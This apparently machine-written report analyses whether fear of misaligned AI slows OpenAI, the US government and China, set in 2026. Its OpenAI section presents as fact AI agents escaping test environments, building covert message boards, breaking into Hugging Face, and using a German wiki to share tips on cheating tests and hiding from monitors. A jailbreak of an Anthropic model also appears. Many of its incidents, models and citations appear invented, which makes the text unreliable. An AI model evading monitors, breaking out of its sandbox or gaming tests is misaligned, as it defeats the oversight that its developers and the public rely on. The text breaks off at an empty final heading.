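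When Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, TIME). OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and set up an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* These changes made it easier to complain but had no visible effect on what OpenAI released.

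Staff also complained that OpenAI was testing its models too quickly. In July 2024 an anonymous source told The Washington Post that the company had planned GPT-4o's launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, a remark repeated in The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The company attributed the shorter tests to greater efficiency, including automation. That is plausible for routine checks, but an outside tester with a few days has little chance of finding a behaviour that appears only in long tasks.

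### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had about six weeks to notice that its agents were escaping their test environments. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

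On 4 July the agents overloaded the software store they were using as a message board, and it crashed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Agents had built a new message board by 8 July, and within days they broke into Hugging Face.

These failures are weak evidence of whether fear restrains executives, because the executives apparently never learned what the first team had seen. The people who could have stopped the test on 27 June either did not recognise the danger or did not think it serious enough to stop it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

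*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) reported that, months before the break-in, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards.

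OpenAI already had a suitable safeguard, which was to monitor models' written reasoning. It did this in many of its training runs, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The emails are therefore the strongest evidence here against the claim that fear of misaligned AI restrains developers, although the employees may have been as worried about theft of the models as about misalignment.

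OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that it had slowed some AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the article by 杨 (2026). OpenAI employees say that Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved. Staff also complained to Wired that pressure to release products was crowding out safety.

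The Times published its story while Altman was on stage presenting products designed to make AI more independent. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, which would make the delay less of a sacrifice.

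Another incident became public only because employees talked. Over about two months, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a neglected German programming wiki, using it to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from monitors. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI then confirmed the incident and denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. That denial was narrower than the employees' accusation, which concerned executives. OpenAI promised a system for reporting such incidents.

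### The break-up of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, had already lost one leader in 2025. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down quietly and announced weeks later that he had become an intern at the company, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. He gave no sign that he had left the role in protest.

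At the end of July 2026, OpenAI split the work of its team assessing catastrophic model risks among existing groups, each responsible for one area of risk, such as biology or hacking. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team but does not dispute the new arrangement. The company had previously dissolved its superalignment team and another that studied readiness for AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (CTech, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

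Brockman's view has some merit, because engineers can easily ignore a separate risk team, and specialists who work beside them may find problems sooner. But those specialists also work beside the people trying to ship the model, and no single team is now responsible for judging all the risks together.

The Next Web suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI would announce the next pause itself or somebody else would discover the need for one. OpenAI has passed that test so far. After the reorganisation, it held back Astra in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, to whom the separate groups report, announced the cancellation.

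### The people OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was fired for opening an executive's email.

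In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI. They say Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and reported the mistake within minutes. They say Balesni was working on an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor, and believed senior leaders supported this. All three deny leaking a story about such models to the press.

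OpenAI said the three employees it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an evaluator. One of its research leaders wrote in a memo that the company gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also agrees with the employees' recommendations to keep admitting outside evaluators, keep models' reasoning monitorable, and let its researchers speak openly with other safety organisations.

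Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. The company could have had a genuine security complaint and still have frightened everyone who works with evaluators. Korbak and colleagues say it did, and that employees no longer know what the rules allow. OpenAI can be judged in practice by whether it gives METR and other evaluators the lasting access that Altman promised in September.

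Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of letting companies supervise themselves. Koch has an interest in the argument because he helps AI whistleblowers, but the basic problem is real, since a company that investigates its own safety staff also controls most of the evidence about why they left.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in January 2026, when it fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Her concerns were not about misalignment. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

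David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned around the time of the October dismissals. He had been there for three and a half years, which made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken, and that releasing products and fixing the problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

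### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry because the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

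Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. If he is right, his colleagues are like a player in a stag hunt who would slow down but expects the rival to go fast.

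Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Unlike the colleague he agreed with, Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he can still influence the company from within.

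Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for slower progress, but he gave other reasons for it, and no evidence links it to Coxon. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon directly, endorsing his concerns and promising a bill to pause AI development.

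### What whistleblower laws protect

As of late 2026, American law protects employees who report lawbreaking but gives little protection to those who report a danger that is not illegal. Training a model that might escape control is not in itself a crime. Proposals to protect AI whistleblowers were still before Congress in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged members to strengthen them and pointed out that an employee can rarely prove that a firing was retaliation.

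California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report some dangers even when those dangers break no law. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law itself, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act.

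Coxon probably would not have qualified for legal protection, because he worked on pretraining. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had qualifying jobs, but the law does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, a journalist or the public. An engineer who discovers that a model is hiding its behaviour may therefore have less protection than the colleague who writes the safety report.

Laws that require companies to report incidents would leave less for whistleblowers to reveal. Nolan found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki incident, but would not say when.

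### Which kinds of dissent slow a company

Employees have most clearly affected a release when testing the model was their job. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found misaligned behaviour, without anyone having to resign or go to the press. In August, OpenAI also told staff who respond to alerts to pause work if they could not quickly rule out a serious problem, which gave them more power to delay it. OpenAI's 2023 board had the strongest formal veto, but its members could not use it when almost the entire workforce opposed them.

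A threat to leave works only if the company needs the people who make it. OpenAI could not have run in 2023 if nearly all of its staff had left, but it could still release models after losing half of its long-term safety researchers. The main evidence that this threat has restrained OpenAI since then is Andrew Freedman's opinion that more researchers would have quit without the August pause. Researchers who build the models, like Coxon, are harder to replace, and losing a group of them at once would probably delay a training run. No such group is known to have left together over misalignment.

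Leaks have made OpenAI change its contracts and admit to an incident it had kept quiet, but no leak has clearly changed a release date. Leaks may have a slower effect by giving politicians something to act on. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

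### How dissent can speed up the field

The best-documented effect of resignations on the pace of AI development was to speed it up. The people who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2020 and 2021 founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's strongest competitor, and a false rumour about Anthropic reportedly hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic has since withheld models and postponed training, so its founders may still have reduced the danger overall.

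Departures may also speed up a company by removing the people most likely to object. After the resignations of 2024, OpenAI shortened some of its safety tests and loosened its Preparedness Framework. Those changes fit the theory, but stronger competition would also explain them. In 2026 OpenAI lost more safety staff and yet paused training twice. Many cautious people also remained. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter about pacing AI.

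Some cautious employees leave one frontier company for another. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its Preparedness team. Scandinaro led the team for about five months before OpenAI divided the team's work, and he now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. The effect of such moves on the race depends on which company was more dangerous and which gave the employee more influence.

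## What the US government has said and done

Heads of AI companies say they need governments to slow all of them at once. In June 2026 the US government showed it can act quickly by making Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. But officials said they did this because they feared misuse by foreign militaries. Some US orders and agreements since 2023 mention loss of control or misalignment, but none of the main federal decisions delayed a model because of those risks.

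| Date | Statement or decision | Main fear | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Misuse, with some loss of control | Companies had to report tests |
| October 2024 | National security memorandum | China and misuse, with some loss of control | Faster government use |
| November 2024 | US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Loss of human control over one decision | None |
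| November 2024 | Commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme | China | None, as Congress did not create it |
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's order | Falling behind | Ended the duty to report |
| February 2025 | Vance's Paris speech | Excessive regulation | Encouraged speed |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | China | Encouraged speed |
| June 2026 | Order on early access to models | Misuse for hacking | Up to 30 days of government access before release |
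| June 2026 | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Misuse by foreign militaries | 18 days of restrictions |
| September 2026 | Bessent's and Trump's refusals to slow down | China | Encouraged speed |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Misalignment and misuse | Voluntary controls, with no delay |

### Biden's last two years

The first principle in President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was that AI "must be safe and secure". It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order's examples of dangerous models were ones that could help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception.

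At least some of the concern about loss of control seems to have been sincere. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about. But the order required companies to report their work to the government without making them delay it or limit the size of their models.

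In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. He also asked the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to check whether new models could behave maliciously on their own, automate the building of other dangerous models, or help people make weapons. Developers took part in this testing voluntarily. An accompanying framework required a human to stay involved in any presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

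The following month Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This joint statement by the two main rivals was narrow. It addressed the risk that a government would hand the decision to AI, not the risk that an AI would take it. Neither country gave up much, since neither had said it planned to hand the decision over, and the statement did not limit how capable AI could become.

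Three days after that meeting, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It cited competition with China and set no conditions about keeping the resulting AI under control. Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in his order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to use AI to speed up science.

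### Trump's first year

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), he told officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI. Biden's order had not made companies wait, so repealing it probably did little to speed them up. The repeal is better evidence of what the new administration thought about the danger.

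Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He said that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He mainly argued against regulation, particularly in Europe. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* took the speech to mean that the US government wanted no part in efforts to slow or pause AI.

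Vance was less certain in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him about loss of control. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI escapes human control. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if that seemed to be happening, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

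Vance did not dismiss the danger in that answer. He treated a pause as something a government might consider, but he doubted that China would join. He sounded like a player in a stag hunt who expects the other hunter to leave. But he feared Chinese AI that served its owners, so his answer does not support the spur claim.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. Trump's introduction called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, partly because the armed forces could not safely rely on unpredictable ones. This treats poor control as an obstacle to using AI. If the research succeeds, agencies will adopt AI faster. Nielsen similarly argues that alignment work makes AI a better product.

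### The order of June 2026

By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had given the administration a reason to look at models before their release. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate between officials worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and those who wanted to avoid burdening the industry.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, with technology executives invited to the Oval Office, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Lawfare attributed the cancellation to phone calls from David Sacks, formerly his White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders. The most prominent public objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's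 *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. It gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). One commentator, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, considered even 30 days a fairly major win for officials concerned about safety and a significant loss for Sacks's side.

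The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) focuses on the danger that people will use AI to attack computers. Under the order, government testers measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency then decides whether these make it a "covered frontier model". If so, its developer can give the government early access and help choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will use the model to find and repair weaknesses. The order also directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. It does not mention alignment or address the possibility that a model might attack a computer without being told to.

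A test of hacking ability can help assess the risk of losing control of a model, because a model that is good at hacking is better equipped to escape. OpenAI's framework makes the same connection. But such a test doesn't measure how a model tends to behave when nobody is watching. Outsiders can't check whether the government also examines this behavior, because its tests are classified. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

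On 5 June Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI with his own. Both called for speed, so Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) overstates the contrast when it describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Trump told agencies to use AI faster but to make sure that systems were "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Officials also wanted control over their suppliers. The new memorandum allowed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against administration policy. In February Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

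Klare sees the two June documents as a turn towards caution, and lists rogue behaviour by AI models among the causes. If he is right, misalignment influenced US policy. But he quotes no official who cited rogue behaviour as a reason, and his other two causes, the dispute with Anthropic and the hacking ability of Mythos, fit the documents better.

### Why the government withdrew Anthropic's models

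Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding any foreign national from accessing Fable 5 or the related, more restricted Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

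The letter gave a brief reason. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Spencer Fane, Amazon's researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find software flaws and write code that exploited them.

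These accounts are compatible, because a foreign service could use the same method. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, later told Congress that the decision was based on "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, he again cited "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

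Fear of misuse may not have been the whole explanation. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously frightened and were punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute.

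Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted customers at the government's request, which weakens the theory that a grudge against Anthropic fully explains the government's actions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Neither a grudge against Anthropic nor fear of foreign spies is a fear of misaligned AI.

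The episode also shows that fear of China can slow American companies down as well as speed them up. Officials wanted the United States to stay ahead, but also wanted to keep its best models from Chinese spies. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The government accepted that risk in June even though no Chinese company had agreed to hold anything back.

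Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the process is in effect compulsory licensing. If so, the government could delay a model that its testers thought might escape control, though it has not publicly delayed one for that reason.

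GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in in July, came from the series that officials had restricted in June. There is no publicly known government order withdrawing OpenAI's models after the break-in. The federal government thus responded more strongly in public to a jailbreak that exposed minor flaws than to a break-in by AI agents that nobody had told to attack. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect, because export controls govern who may have a model, not how its developer tests it.

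### "We can't pause"

On 8 September 2026, two days after OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because China would not join one. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said, according to Axios.

Taken literally, Bessent's remark means that losing to China would be about as bad as anything that could happen. In the worked example, this puts b, the value of a rival's victory, near zero. An actor with b at zero goes fast against a slow rival unless going fast adds more than a 50% chance of catastrophe. Against a fast rival, it goes fast at any risk short of certain catastrophe. Bessent could therefore have refused to pause whether he thought the danger was serious or negligible, and we can't tell from the remark which he believed.

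Trump's refusal later that month to slow AI development is more revealing. He had just agreed with Xi to share information about the dangers of AI. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that critics wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to Condon. Condon also reports that Trump believes fears about AI are overblown.

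A large lead makes it easier to slow down, because the leader can use some of it to work on safety and still stay ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked American companies to do this. Trump instead gave the size of the lead as a reason to keep going. His reasoning makes much more sense if he sees little danger in AI itself than if he fears losing control of it but feels unable to wait.

### The White House Accord

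On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of promises with a page of signatures. Unlike the June order, it deals directly with misalignment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
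2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The wording about unintended hacking followed admissions by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had gone beyond their test environments, so the accord is fairly good evidence that misaligned behaviour had reached the president's agenda. It is weak evidence of restraint, because it does not require companies to delay training or release, creates no legal duty, and leaves any laws for later. It also added little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already agreed to accept outside evaluators.

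Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to Basu. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. On the same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology and ordered federal agencies to call it "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

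Sacks responded more sharply to the legislation that Amodei proposed in November. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. This accusation about Anthropic's motives could be true even if the danger were real, so it does not rebut the argument for slowing down.

### Officials who do cite loss of control

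The clearest warnings come from people who have left the government. In October 2025 Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The statement lists loss of control alongside unemployment, loss of freedom and threats to national security, so their signatures do not show which concern mattered most to them.

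Dean Ball worked on Trump's Action Plan before joining OpenAI. He and a former adviser from the other party warned in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026) that AI posed immediate national security risks and that Washington lacked urgency. By September he was writing that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". His record suggests that a person can help write a plan for winning the AI race and also fear losing control of AI, although his views may have changed after he left the White House.

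Serving officials usually talk about control in a different sense. In May 2026 Vance told graduating Air Force officers that human judgement must remain in charge of AI in war, according to New Kerala's *JD Vance* (2026). He was warning them against handing moral decisions to a machine, which commanders could choose not to do. On 30 June CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' abilities to nuclear weapons. He was expressing fear of the technology's power, not of AI pursuing its own goals. Neither man gave loss of control as a reason to build AI more slowly.

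This silence is weak evidence of what officials believe. Someone who advises the president on China has little reason to say in public that American AI might escape, and intelligence assessments of the danger would probably be secret.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have written bills that would slow AI out of concern about loss of control, but Congress has not passed any. The most direct is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would bar them from deploying the systems unless they complied. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Testers would assess whether a system might escape control and how useful it would be to enemies.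 The bill could delay a release, but a developer could keep training during the tests.

Senator Bernie Sanders has promised a bill that would go further by pausing AI development. He made the promise in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the link to loss of control is unusually clear. Over the summer, members of the House were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which, judging by its title, also seems to address loss of control. Requiring that models can be switched off would make them safer to run but might not slow their development.

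Other proposals might remove restraints. In June 2026 members of both parties circulated a draft that would create national rules for AI but temporarily override some state laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). Trump had signed an order against conflicting state AI laws in December 2025, and the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. National rules could slow companies more or less than the state laws they replaced, depending on the details.

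In July 2025 the Senate also voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote shows that senators were unwilling to simply free the industry from state regulation. But it is weak evidence of how much they feared misaligned AI, because they had many reasons to oppose the ban, including protecting children, musicians and the powers of the states.

### Do officials discount the danger or race because of it?

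Some officials may oppose a slowdown because they think loss of control is unlikely, so slowing down would only help China. Others may think it is a serious danger but expect China to build the same AI anyway. Either might say "China won't pause", and most official statements about the race do not show which view the official holds.

Sacks mainly discounts the danger, at least judging by his statements in 2025. That August he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that progress had not produced the runaway, self-improving AI some people had predicted. Trump also discounts it, given his remarks about the lead over China and his reported view that the fears are overblown. Vance's interview is the best evidence for the other reading, because he considered a case in which AI was getting out of control and said his decision might depend on China. Bessent's remark is consistent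 with both readings.

Trump's decisions on chips are also evidence against the idea that his government is racing mainly because it fears Chinese AI. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are useful for training advanced models, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Defenders of these sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the sales also give those developers more computing power, which would be odd for a government that believes nothing else matters once China pulls ahead.

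Officials could also want speed even if they take the danger seriously and don't fear a careless rival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes a disagreement about whether racing is dangerous. Kreps argues that the greatest risk lies in a long period when neither country knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies that fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. No official quoted here used Kreps's argument, but because an official could hold that view, we can't infer what someone thinks about alignment just from their wish for speed.

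To support the claim that fear of misaligned AI spurs racing, an official would need to have said that China might lose control of its AI and that America must therefore develop advanced AI first. Amodei has argued this, but Vance, Bessent and Trump spoke of a China that would dominate or overtake the United States. Their statements support the view that fear of a rival drives racing. The American race with China also began before most officials had heard of misalignment, so fear of misalignment is unlikely to have started it.

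A better test would be to ask Bessent and Trump what they would do if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped training its most advanced models. An official who races only because China will not pause should then be willing to pause too, while one who discounts the danger would see a chance to extend the US lead.

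## What the Chinese government has said and done

In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "forestall loss of control" of AI. No known Chinese rule or company decision has delayed a frontier model to prevent such a loss. Chinese regulators hold back AI products mainly to keep forbidden content out of them, and the central government urges companies to build and use AI faster.

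### From a car to a horse

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven men who lead the Communist Party, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, reports that he warned against unchecked global competition in AI. He also compared AI to a car, saying that a driver who cannot rely on the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. Ding was recommending safety measures as a way to develop AI quickly. A government that thinks this way will fund safety research and emergency plans, but will slow development only if it decides that its safety measures don't work.

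The next month the central government included AI security in its revised national emergency plan, which also covers earthquakes and epidemics. A later standard on responding to AI emergencies covers content, data and cyber incidents but barely addresses the dangers of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

On 25 April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. He said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He also stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI and the need for better Chinese chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective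 Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the official summary. Four days later Xi visited an AI incubator in Shanghai. The state news agency's report on the visit, Xinhua's *Xi inspects AI industry in Shanghai, calling for its development* (2025), mentioned his earlier wish for a "head start" but not his warning.

Xi has probably heard the argument about misalignment. The academic who lectured the Politburo at that session warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). In January 2026 Xi mentioned loss of control to the Politburo in a discussion of future technologies in general. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says his Shanghai speech that July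 was the first known time he applied the phrase to AI in particular.

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, said that AI must stay "always under human control". He also called for open-source AI, praised China's programme for spreading AI through the economy, and hoped that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". This was much the same policy that Ding had described by comparing AI to a car.

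By September 2026 China's AI regulator had also flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, thinks that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind, and take it more seriously now that those models are approaching the frontier. We would expect this change if the leaders' fear of misalignment were real. Lu adds that China also has a new incentive to look responsible, because it wants to lead on AI governance and win foreign users.

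### What "controllable" means

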